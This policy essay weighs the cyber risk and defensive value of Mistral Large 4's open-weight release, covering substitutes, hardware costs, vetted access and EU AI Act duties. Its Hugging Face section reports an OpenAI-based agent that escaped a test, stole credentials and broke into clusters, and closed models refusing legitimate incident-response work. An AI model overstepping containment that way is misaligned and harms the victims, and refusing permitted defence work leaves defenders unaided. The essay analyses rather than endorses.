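In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) modified the larger gpt-oss model as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing, but not enough to build such a model from scratch. They made a version that almost never refused, and tried to make other versions as capable as possible at tasks related to biological weapons and hacking. OpenAI kept all of these versions private.

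They tested the model's hacking ability on capture-the-flag exercises and five simulated networks, and compared it with o3, one of OpenAI's best closed models at the time. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", its label for a model that significantly increases existing routes to severe harm.

The extra training raised scores on professional-level exercises only slightly, within the margin of error, and they stayed below o3's. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Removing the refusals made no difference because gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tasks. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching source code in private, but that many would attract attention on a live network. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model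 Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, but only on biology. On most of those tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. For cybersecurity, OpenAI showed that gpt-oss was not very capable, but did not measure how much risk it added beyond other open models. That was enough in 2025, because a model that can't complete a simulated attack adds little risk, whatever other models can do.

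It would not be enough for a model like Large 4. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches. Newer models are much better at long tasks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their cyber safeguards switched off, the two models beat AISI's hardest range in every completed run, although nobody had deliberately planted a way in. Open models are behind, but Kimi K3 completed a simpler 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, on a simulated company network with no active defenders.

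A developer can no longer rely on a model's low skill to make its release safe, so the case for release depends more on how the model compares with others. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes current evaluations as "better at raising alarms than providing the assurance needed". For example, OpenAI's failed attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous was good evidence that others would struggle, but attackers with better data or tools might have done better.

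### Who can run the model

The release adds risk only through people who can use the weights, and their ability to do so depends largely on how much computer memory they have. The table compares Large 4 with three other open models. The size of GLM-5.3 comes from the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and that of Kimi K3 from *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026). The last column is the minimum number of 80-gigabyte chips needed to hold only the four-bit weights.

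| Open model | Parameters | Size at 8 bits | Size at 4 bits | 80 GB chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | 0.12 TB | 0.06 TB | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 320 billion | 0.32 TB | 0.16 TB | 2 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 1.05 TB | 0.53 TB | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB | 18 |

A model needs more memory than this, because it also has to store the text it is processing. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3. A common server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, so running Large 4 at four bits leaves about 115 gigabytes for everything else. At eight bits, the model needs two such servers or newer chips with more memory.

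Renting a server like this is expensive for a hobbyist, but a successful criminal group could easily afford it. Kapoor and colleagues cite a price of $1.80 an hour for one older 80-gigabyte chip in February 2024. At that rate, eight chips cost $14.40 an hour, or about $10,400 for a 30-day month. Newer chips cost more to rent, but even at three times the price, eight would cost about $31,000 a month. An attacker who needed the model only for a weekend would pay about $2,100 at that higher price.

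Large 4 can also run slowly without any of these chips, with its weights kept in a server's ordinary memory. The 49 billion active parameters take up about 25 gigabytes at four bits, and the server has to read all of them for each token it writes. A server that reads 500 gigabytes a second can therefore write at most 20 tokens a second, or a million in about 14 hours. Somebody studying one program in private could tolerate that speed, but it would be far too slow for attacking 200 organisations at once.

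Mistral's own service costs much less than a rented server for most jobs. At the price Maier gives, $0.70 per million input tokens, the 1.4 billion tokens that the planning agents read in one of Vapor Panda's intrusions would have cost $980. An attacker who pays more to self-host gets secrecy and freedom from Mistral's controls.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) divides the possible users of an open model into four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers with a single server, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to the model's developer. Ordinary users can't host or retrain a trillion-parameter model, but a criminal business could host a copy that doesn't refuse requests and sell these users access. The hardware requirements therefore limit how many people can modify and host Large 4 without limiting how many can use it.

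Attackers who face these costs have easier options. GLM-5.3 takes up less than a third as much memory as Large 4 and leads open models on Epoch AI's cyber index, although Large 4 beats it on Artificial Analysis's. DeepSeek's models can be very cheap to run through a hosting company. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that a simulated network attack using 100 million tokens would cost about $85 at advertised prices with the closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

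### The argument that the release adds little

Mistral's defenders can argue that anyone who wanted an open model for hacking already had a better one. An attacker choosing purely on the Cyber Index would take DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or MiMo-V2.6-Pro. One choosing on exploit-building or memory requirements would take GLM-5.3. If attackers use only the best model available, the added skill from a new release is:

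added skill = new model's score − best existing score, or zero if the new model scores lower

Large 4 scores 51% on the Cyber Index, below DeepSeek's 57%, so on this measure its release added no risk. Evidence that GLM-5.3 is dangerous strengthens this argument. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious actors could do. If they are right, much of the damage had been done before Mistral released Large 4.

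Commey makes a related point in a mathematical model of release decisions. Keeping a model private only delays people who can't get a substitute. Commey writes the capability that a release adds for a group, at a chosen date, as:

added capability = q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to the group, λ is the rate at which the group would find a substitute, and t is the time in years. In Commey's illustrative baseline, λ is 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers. After one year, 61% of them would have found a substitute anyway, so the release adds only 39% of q. Opportunistic attackers, who do little to look for substitutes, have a λ near zero and gain almost all of q.

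Even unskilled attackers gained little from Large 4, because substitutes, some with weaker refusals, were free to download before 29 October. They would be a greater concern for a developer releasing the first highly capable open model. The exceptions are tasks on which Large 4 is unusually good, since the other models are only partial substitutes there. Commey's model of release decisions uses assumed numbers rather than measurements, and each of the four policies it compares, from controlled access to immediate release, comes out best under some of those assumptions.

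Some commentators, such as Lambert (2026) in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, think that even the stronger open models have added less risk than people feared. In early October, Lambert argued that there was little public sign of change more than a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. He had also written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos had leaked in April. A wave of serious vulnerabilities and reported hacks followed later in October. On 30 October, Lambert still largely stood by his argument, but he admitted to being nervous about it and no longer thought "fine" was necessarily the right word. He pointed out that Epoch's Firefox exploit was only one step in an attack, since a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page containing it.

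### Small steps add up

A series of releases can be dangerous even when each one adds little to the last. Suppose ten models come out in turn, and each increases the expected harm by 3%. Every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but together:

1.03^10 ≈ 1.34

Expected harm has risen by 34%, and nobody had to justify an increase of that size. Wallace and colleagues warned in their own study that a series of open releases could gradually reach a dangerous level of risk in this way, without any obvious jump. They recommended considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Tse and colleagues make the same point in a framework they wrote with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3.

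Open models have recently improved in sizable steps. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 24% in June 2026, Kimi K3 scored 32% in July, and GLM-5.3 scored 54% in August, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A model released in September with a score of 55% would have scored one point higher than the best open model at the time and 31 points higher than the best one from June.

Some developers compare their models with other open models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) defines a "Limited" cyber risk partly as "no material expansion of the threat landscape relative to comparable open-weight models". This standard is reasonable for one release, but it becomes easier to meet each time somebody releases a more capable open model. European law also compares a model with similar ones for some purposes.

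One remedy is for a developer to also compare its model with a fixed baseline, such as the best open model as of January 2026, and publish that result beside the usual comparison. Another is to set an absolute limit, for example on how often a retrained copy of the model can take over a well-defended simulated network. A developer would then have to hold back a model that exceeded the limit, even if a competitor had already released a similar one.

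Mistral's defenders can reasonably reply that the 34% total assumes every release adds 3%, while a model that attackers have no reason to choose adds nothing. Large 4 did not raise the highest open score on the Cyber Index, so by that measure it was not one of the releases that added risk. DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models would also still have been available if Mistral had withheld Large 4.

The reply assumes that attackers use only the best model, which Lebovic's result gives reason to doubt. It is also weaker for memory errors in C and C++, where Large 4 may have raised the highest score. If every developer reasons that its own restraint would achieve nothing, none will hold back, including the one whose model really is an advance. Solving that problem requires agreements between companies or governments. It is weak grounds for either blaming Mistral alone or treating its decision as harmless.

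### Wider spread and further training

Large 4 might add risk by leading more Western companies and public bodies to run a capable security model on their own networks, where an intruder or a dishonest employee could misuse it. Many of these organizations avoid Chinese models, and Large 4 is the strongest open model from outside China.

Criminals, however, have shown no such reluctance about Chinese models. Most of the new users who choose Mistral because they trust it will be legitimate, so they will add to defence as well as to exposure. Hijacked copies are a plausible danger, and organisations can reduce it with the measures for self-hosting, but we can't judge its size because there are no public cases.

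The effect of further training is a more serious uncertainty. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as writing that "every gain comes from post-training", the later stage of training that includes reinforcement learning. If so, Z.ai raised the ExploitBench score from 24% to 54% without building a new base model, and anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June mainly lacked Z.ai's data, staff and computing power to do the same. Mistral reported a similar pattern when it published the weights, writing that gains from reinforcement learning were accelerating "with no signs of saturation".

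A well-funded group could therefore make Large 4 considerably better at attacks than its current scores suggest. OpenAI got a different result in 2025, when extra training barely improved gpt-oss. This may be partly because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss heavily and its cyber data covered a limited range of skills. Model size may also matter, since Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capabilities more in larger models.

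The same group could also retrain GLM-5.3, at a lower cost because the model is smaller, so a fair estimate of marginal risk compares a retrained Large 4 with retrained competitors. Wallace and colleagues retrained only gpt-oss in their biology comparison, and they acknowledged that this underestimated the other open models. If retraining improves all open models by about the same amount, Large 4's marginal risk stays small while the total risk rises. The marginal risk would grow only if retraining improved Large 4 unusually well, and no published test shows whether it would.

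### Preparing for models that nobody can recall

If one developer's restraint makes little difference, society can still reduce the harm by becoming harder to attack. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that societal resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks. For cybersecurity, this means faster patching, software with fewer flaws, networks that limit how far an intruder can get, and tested recovery plans.

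Unlike controls on individual models, resilience also works against models that are already public, jailbroken closed models, and attackers who use no AI. It suits recent attacks, in which old passwords and unpatched systems mattered more than new techniques. It also directly reduces the marginal risk of a release. If every Firefox user received a fix on the day it became public, an AI model that can exploit the patch gap in two days would add almost no risk.

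Tse and colleagues build this into their proposed limits, under which the same model can be acceptable in a society with strong defences and unacceptable in one without them. The idea is sensible but hard to apply to a public download, because the weights become available in every country at once. A release that Germany can cope with may overwhelm a country with few security specialists.

A developer can also use resilience as an excuse to publish a risky model. It can promise that hospitals, schools and small businesses will adapt while paying little of the cost of making them more secure. In Commey's economic account, a company may release models too freely when it gains customers and influence while other people suffer the harm from misuse.

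AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a preparation period, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. It measured that lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. A browser maker can do a lot in four months, but a hospital that depends on a scanner whose manufacturer no longer issues patches may need years to replace it.

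## Weighing what defenders gain

Mistral argues that defenders need a model that nobody can restrict or take away. Closed models refuse legitimate security work, and an organisation that depends on one can lose access during an incident. Pierre Stock told Nolan that closed models may also limit how much customers can use them, and that banks, manufacturers and other regulated firms ask above all for "business continuity". Refusals and a loss of access both caused trouble in the summer of 2026, a few months before Large 4 came out.

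### The refusals at Hugging Face

From 9 to 13 July, an AI agent attacked Hugging Face and broke into part of its production infrastructure. The agent was running on OpenAI models that had escaped from a test, though Hugging Face did not know this at the time. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on one of the machines that process uploads. The agent then stole credentials and moved into several internal clusters. The company's AI-based monitoring detected the attack, and its staff had to reconstruct the agent's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events.

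Hugging Face first tried closed models. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and did in hours what would usually take days. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) summarises the later report in which Hugging Face first named the closed models. They were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

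In its disclosure, Hugging Face didn't say how much time it lost before switching. The refusals didn't stop it from detecting the attack, and OpenAI (2026) wrote that Hugging Face had already begun containing the intrusion when the two companies' teams made contact. But most companies would have taken longer to switch. Hugging Face is the main website for open models, so it had the hardware and staff to set one up quickly.

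Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." Delangue's business depends on open models, and the company's disclosure is more cautious. In it, Hugging Face advises defenders to have a model ready to run on their own infrastructure before an incident, but adds that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

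Willison (2026), a software developer, called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) quotes Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London, who argues that restricting defenders while attackers have capable models creates "an asymmetric disadvantage". The incident is good evidence that refusals can hinder a defender. It doesn't show how easily criminals get around refusals, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced its models' refusals and left off its usual filters for the test. AsiaOne also notes that attackers in other recent breaches had tricked models by pretending to do defensive work, so a provider can't believe everyone who claims to be responding to an incident.

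### What Large 4 adds for defenders

Hugging Face solved its problem with a model that anyone could already download. If the availability of other open models counts in Mistral's favour when estimating the added risk, it has to count against Mistral when estimating the benefit:

marginal benefit = harm defenders prevent with the release − harm they would prevent without it

The release doesn't help attackers and defenders equally, because criminals freely use Chinese models that some Western banks and public bodies avoid. Stock told Nolan that Chinese models may face future export controls and that someone could alter a model to leak a company's secrets. He has an obvious interest in raising these fears, and a model on a properly isolated network can't send secrets out. But a defence ministry can rule out a supplier without proof. Large 4 may be the first open model of its quality that such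 an organisation can use.

It is also unclear whether Large 4 would have analysed Hugging Face's log. Mistral trained it to refuse malicious requests, and a file full of attack commands looks malicious. A company that hosts the model itself can retrain it if it refuses too much, but not easily during an attack, so a security team should test the model on logs from old incidents before relying on it.

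### The June suspension

On 12 June, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Its other models stayed available.

The letter gave no details of the government's security concern. Anthropic believed the concern was a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The company argued that other public models could do the same and that defenders did such work every day. If Anthropic was right, the government withdrew a model over the kind of dual-use work that Mistral advertises.

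The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*, reports that a group of American organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 under a separate government approval.

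The suspension confirms that customers can lose a closed model in one evening, without warning and through no fault of their own. But security teams probably lost less than the length of the outage suggests. Anthropic had announced Fable 5 only three days earlier, so few teams could have come to depend on it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Fable 5 already passed some high-risk cybersecurity requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which the directive didn't affect. Users of Mythos 5 lost more. Anthropic's statement apologised for the disruption but didn't mention any customer losing a model in the middle of an incident.

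A self-hosted copy of Large 4 would have kept working through an order like this. A company that uses Large 4 through Mistral's API could lose access, but it could look for another host or run its own copy. Downloaded Chinese models have the same advantage. Export controls might stop a company from getting the next version of GLM, but by Stock's own argument nobody can cut off weights that are already public.

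Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had warned a French commission of inquiry about dependence on American models. The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France* reports that he urged the army not to let Mythos scan its code, because the resulting dependency would be almost impossible to reverse. He also claimed that Mistral's own models or Chinese ones could find the same vulnerabilities. If he is right, French defenders have an alternative to Mythos, but attackers who download those models can find the vulnerabilities too.

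### What Mistral's partners have reported

There is little evidence that Large 4 itself helps defenders in practice. Booz Allen has reported a result, but only in an endorsement in Mistral's release post. The firm reported that Large 4 detected as many flaws as other leading models, and praised its "compelling cost curve", presumably meaning that it does the job cheaply. Booz Allen gives no scores or prices and doesn't name the other models. It also says it can adapt Large 4 for its clients, so it may earn money from the model.

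Booz Allen has disclosed more about other tests. In a report on Chinese models, Booz Allen (2026) named the five models it compared and described the tasks, which included finding ten planted security flaws. Similar detail about Large 4 would let other security teams judge whether the result applies to them.

Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral AI ouvre à Orange Cyberdefense l'accès anticipé à une version spécialisée* (2026) describes an agreement that gives Orange Cyberdefense early access to a specialised version of Large 4. The company plans to start with penetration tests and technical audits. It also plans to evaluate the model for investigating attacks, where it might speed up log analysis. Human experts will remain responsible for critical actions. Orange Cyberdefense has not reported any findings, and the partners have given no date for any resulting service. Orange Cyberdefense intends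 to keep using other companies' models.

Its chief executive, Hugues Foulon, said that defence has to "change scale" because threats are becoming faster and more automated. This explains why Orange wants such a tool, but it isn't a judgement of how well Large 4 works.

Mistral's own evidence includes a demonstration in which the model investigates malware unlike anything in its training. This is close to what Hugging Face needed in July, but Mistral could have chosen its best example for the demonstration.

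### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Even if Large 4 finds flaws well, defenders benefit only once somebody repairs them. Anthropic's experience suggests that repair is the slower part. Through Project Glasswing, the company has given Mythos models to selected organisations that run or maintain important software, and it keeps a public ledger of flaws found by AI. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the security firm VulnCheck, in a critical review of the ledger, had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. That makes about 4% fixed:

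217 / (217 + 4,866) ≈ 4.3%

The true share of flaws repaired may be higher. Some maintainers may have repaired a flaw without anyone updating the ledger, and others may have received their reports only recently. Some reports may describe flaws too minor to be worth fixing. But even if the actual number of repairs were five times as high, nearly four-fifths of the flaws would remain unrepaired.

Better search alone doesn't help defenders much if they can't fix flaws as fast as they find them. Suppose the volunteers behind an open-source project can check and fix 10 flaws a month, and people used to report 8. If an AI model raises the number of reports to 30, the backlog grows by 20 a month, or 240 in a year. If the model also drafts patches and this doubles the volunteers' speed, the backlog still grows by 120 in a year. The volunteers do gain something if they can quickly identify the worst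 10 or 20 of the 30 flaws and fix those first.

Large 4 can both find flaws and draft patches, which could help defenders. People still have to release each patch, and they have to review it first because AI models often fix only part of the problem. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced grants from Anthropic to address the shortage of maintainers' time. The grants are for patching widely used projects and for automating the process in ways that other projects can copy, starting with a small number of pilot grants.

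An unrepaired flaw becomes more dangerous when attackers can run the same search that found it. Reporting the flaw privately to a maintainer doesn't alert attackers, but they may find it themselves by running a similar model on the same code. Publishing Large 4 gives maintainers and attackers the search tool at the same time, and maintainers must still repair the flaws they find before they benefit.

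### Who gains first from a public flaw

Who benefits first depends on who controls the software. A bank that finds a flaw in its own website can fix it the same day, before anyone outside knows about it. The bank gains first. With software that runs on other people's machines, the maintainer has to publish a fix and wait for every user to install it. Attackers can study the fix too, and they need only one working exploit to threaten everyone who hasn't updated. In that case the attackers gain first, and each user remains exposed for:

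days exposed = day the user installs the patch − day attackers have a working exploit

Suppose attackers need 4 days to build an exploit after a fix becomes public, and a company takes 30 days to install the fix. The table shows what happens if a model makes one side twice as fast.

| Case | Exploit ready | Patch installed | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side speeds up | Day 4 | Day 30 | 26 |
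| Attackers work twice as fast | Day 2 | Day 30 | 28 |
| The company patches twice as fast | Day 4 | Day 15 | 11 |

Companies that patch slowly lose little when attackers get a better model, because they were already exposed for most of the month. They gain a lot from patching sooner, but a model that reads code can't do much about the usual causes of delay, such as waiting for a maintenance window or testing that an update won't break anything. By contrast, a company that installs patches on day 5 was exposed for only one day, and a faster attacker raises that to three.

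Large 4 could still help a company during the wait by identifying the most urgent patches or writing rules that detect attempts to exploit the flaw. Mistral advertises both uses.

### Vetted access as an alternative

A developer can also help defenders by relaxing a closed model's restrictions for people it has vetted. After the Hugging Face incident, the analyst Shrenik Kothari argued in AsiaOne that American companies should move from refusing everyone towards "controlled capability allocation". Anthropic and OpenAI already had such programmes.

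Mistral also reserves a version of Large 4 for vetted users, even though it objects to other companies' restrictions. Antipov reports that the company is preparing a separate variant for penetration testing, vulnerability analysis and simulated attacks, which vetted corporate partners may use only on their own systems or with the owner's explicit consent. This is probably the version that Orange Cyberdefense will get. Mistral evidently thinks some capabilities are too risky to give to everyone.

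Anthropic explains its process in much more detail. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, all of which include Claude Mythos 5.2:

- *Defense Access* covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether flaws are real. Individuals can apply with a government-issued photo ID, and organisations with their registration details. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
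- *Red Team Access* also covers authorised attacks and exploit development. Only organisations can apply, with evidence such as a testing accreditation, and up to 75 people in each may use it. The target is two weeks, but reviews are taking longer.
- *Specialized Access* is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows up to 25 users per organisation, and Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government.

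By default, approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems. A consultancy needs a second approval to use the model for its clients, and it can't yet offer them a product that lets them prompt the model directly. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also says that an organisation might not get in if Anthropic can't verify it or worries that somebody could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

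OpenAI encourages defenders to apply to its equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, and accepted Hugging Face into it after the breach. The table compares these programmes with the public release.

| Route | Who can use it | Who can't | What the developer can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large 4's public weights | Anyone with the hardware or a willing host | People with neither | Nothing already downloaded |
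| Mistral's restricted variant | Checked corporate partners | Individuals and other companies | Access to copies that Mistral hosts |
| Anthropic's programme | Verified applicants on paid plans, with stricter checks for higher tiers | Free users and applicants that Anthropic can't verify or considers too risky | All access |
| OpenAI's programme | Approved defenders | Defenders without approval | All access |

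If Mistral lets partners run the restricted variant on their own machines, it can end their contract but has no sure way to delete their copy. The other programmes depend on hosted models, so the developer can withdraw access. Anthropic reserves the right to do this at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. This lets it stop a customer who turns out to be an attacker, but it also gives the company a lot of power over honest customers. Axios observed that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools.

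### Whether vetted access would have been enough

Hugging Face would probably have met fewer refusals in July if it had joined a vetted programme beforehand. But Anthropic's programme covered only Opus and Sonnet models at the time, so Fable could still have refused. Anthropic also warns that some permitted work may still be blocked for approved users.

Applying during the attack would have been much less useful, because the agent was active for about four days. Anthropic's current two-day target would have used up half of that time, and in October the target was still seven business days. Self-hosting also requires preparation before an incident, since a company without suitable hardware couldn't have copied Hugging Face's solution in an afternoon.

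The attacker's log referred to stolen credentials, and Hugging Face avoided sending them to another company by running GLM-5.2 in-house. Approval for Anthropic's programme would not have kept the data private, because the programme normally requires customers to let the company retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. Anthropic plans to let some organisations store that data in cloud infrastructure they control, but the model would still run as a hosted service.

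Vetting would have helped even less with the June suspension. Anthropic controlled access to Mythos 5 more tightly than access to Fable 5, but Mythos 5 users still lost access. Approved American organisations regained it early, but that did not help a bank in Paris. A European company that wants protection against another such order needs a second supplier outside the United States or a model running on its own hardware.

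Both events therefore support Mistral's claim that some defenders need a model they can run themselves, but they don't show that everyone needs to be able to download it. Mistral could have given the weights only to vetted banks, hospitals, security firms and public agencies. These organizations could then have avoided the provider's filters, kept sensitive logs private and continued using the model if Mistral cut off its own service. Independent researchers and volunteer maintainers would not have received the weights, but few of them can host a trillion-parameter model, and Mistral could have offered them a hosted version with checks like Anthropic's.

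Private copies can leak, however. If each organisation independently has a chance p of leaking its copy in a year, the chance of at least one leak among n organisations is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If Large 4 had been released to only 100 organisations, each with an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would have been about 63%. Such a restricted release would probably have delayed public access by a year or so, but many attackers would have had little reason to wait because GLM-5.3 was already free to download.

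## Checking the release against the law

Mistral didn't need official approval to publish Large 4. The main law that applies is the European Union's AI Act, which places duties on developers rather than licensing models in advance. These duties are much more demanding if a model has *systemic risk*, meaning its advanced capabilities could cause serious harm on a large scale.

The rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the phase of 'substantive enforcement'"), reports that a recent amendment to the Act, the AI Omnibus, postponed rules for high-risk AI systems and banned some sexual content, but mentions no change to the duties for general-purpose models.

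Two documents explain those duties in more detail. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how the Commission interprets the Act. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The second is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments published in July 2025, which Mistral signed that summer.

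### Whether Large 4 has systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, the additions and multiplications a computer performs. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token: two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For Large 4, with its 49 billion active parameters, the threshold is therefore at:

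10^25 ÷ (6 × 49 billion) ≈ 34 trillion tokens

The Commission's version of this formula uses total parameters, but it is meant for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Using all 1.05 trillion of Large 4's parameters would greatly overstate the computation and put the threshold at only 1.6 trillion tokens. The Commission's more general method counts the operations a model performs, which supports using the active parameters.

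Mistral is not known to have disclosed how many tokens it used. A figure above 34 trillion would not be unusual, since one example in the guidelines is a model with just 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion. With 36 trillion tokens, Large 4 would have needed about 1.06 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than the threshold.

The guidelines also allow developers to estimate training compute from the hardware:

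operations = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × average utilisation

Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. Each can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, but training never uses a chip's full speed. The table shows how long the whole cluster would take to reach the threshold.

| Average utilisation | Days to reach 10^25 operations |
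|---|---|
| 20% | 61 |
| 30% | 41 |
| 40% | 30 |

Training a model of this size often takes months, so Large 4 probably passed the threshold. This is only an estimate, because Mistral hasn't said how long the training took or whether it used all the chips throughout. Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and generating private training data also count towards the total, so the three extra weeks of training after the preview brought the model closer to the threshold or further past it.

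Mistral should know whether Large 4 crosses the threshold, because the Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins and to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross. There is no public sign of whether Mistral did so for Large 4. Cornelißen reports that a detailed technical report is still to come, which might give the figures. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk.

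### How Mistral could contest the classification

A developer whose model crosses the threshold can argue that the model doesn't have systemic risk because its capabilities don't match those of the most advanced models. Mistral would have a reasonable case on general ability. Cornelißen reports that Large 4 scores 26 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, against 59 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. The standard also rises as the best models improve, so a model that would have counted as highly advanced in 2025 might not in late 2026.

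Mistral's marketing would make it harder to argue that the model lacks advanced capabilities in an area where misuse could do serious harm. The company called the preview "one of the world's strongest AI models for cybersecurity" and ranked it among the top five on the Cyber Index. The European Commission would presumably ask how a model described this way could lack such capabilities.

Mistral would bear the burden of proof, and its duties would continue while the Commission considered the case. Mistral couldn't rely on its 96.6% refusal rate, because the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model from the classification.

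If Large 4 turned out to be below the threshold, the Commission could still designate it as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. To do so, the Commission would have to find that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

### Whether the open-source exemption applies

The Act exempts some open models from part of the rules. Their developers don't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or prepare information for companies that build products with the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Exempt developers outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there, but this makes no difference to Mistral, which is French.

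To qualify as open source, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. Mistral's licence probably does not qualify, because companies that sell access to hosted models need a separate agreement with Mistral for any commercial use. The Commission's examples of disqualifying terms include "requirements to obtain separate commercial licences for specific use cases". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* also lists this restriction as disqualifying.

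The restriction applies to a whole line of business, so Mistral would be making a weak argument if it replied that most companies can use Large 4 freely and that the guidelines aren't binding. The previous model, Large 3, was released under the Apache 2.0 licence and wouldn't have had this problem.

The Commission is more lenient towards restrictions meant to prevent harm. It accepts proportionate licence terms against uses that seriously threaten public safety or security, and lets developers verify users before a download if they don't discriminate unfairly. Mistral's licence could therefore have banned attacks on other people's systems without losing the exemption. Limiting downloads to vetted banks and security firms would have been harder to reconcile with the exemption, which is for models that anyone interested can obtain, modify and pass on.

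The exemption hardly matters for the risk of cyber misuse, however, because it does not apply to models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the additional duties for such models, including notification, apply to open-source ones too.

### What the duties would require on cyber offence

If Large 4 has systemic risk, Mistral must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against intruders. These duties applied before Mistral released the weights, because the Commission counts a model as on the market once its developer first offers it in the EU through an API, which Mistral did on 6 October. The Commission treats later training by the same developer as part of the same model's lifecycle, so Mistral also had to assess the improvements it made after the preview.

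The Code turns these general duties into specific steps. In the July 2025 version, cyber offence is one of four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess. The others are harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The evaluation has to measure the model's full capabilities, using methods comparable to those of the people who might misuse it. For a model that anyone can download, this should include fine-tuning it and giving it good attack tools. Mistral's published refusal rate would therefore not be enough on its own. The company could cite Large 4's poor result in BB Arena as evidence of limited ability, but it would also need to test a retrained copy. The Code normally calls for independent outside evaluators as well.

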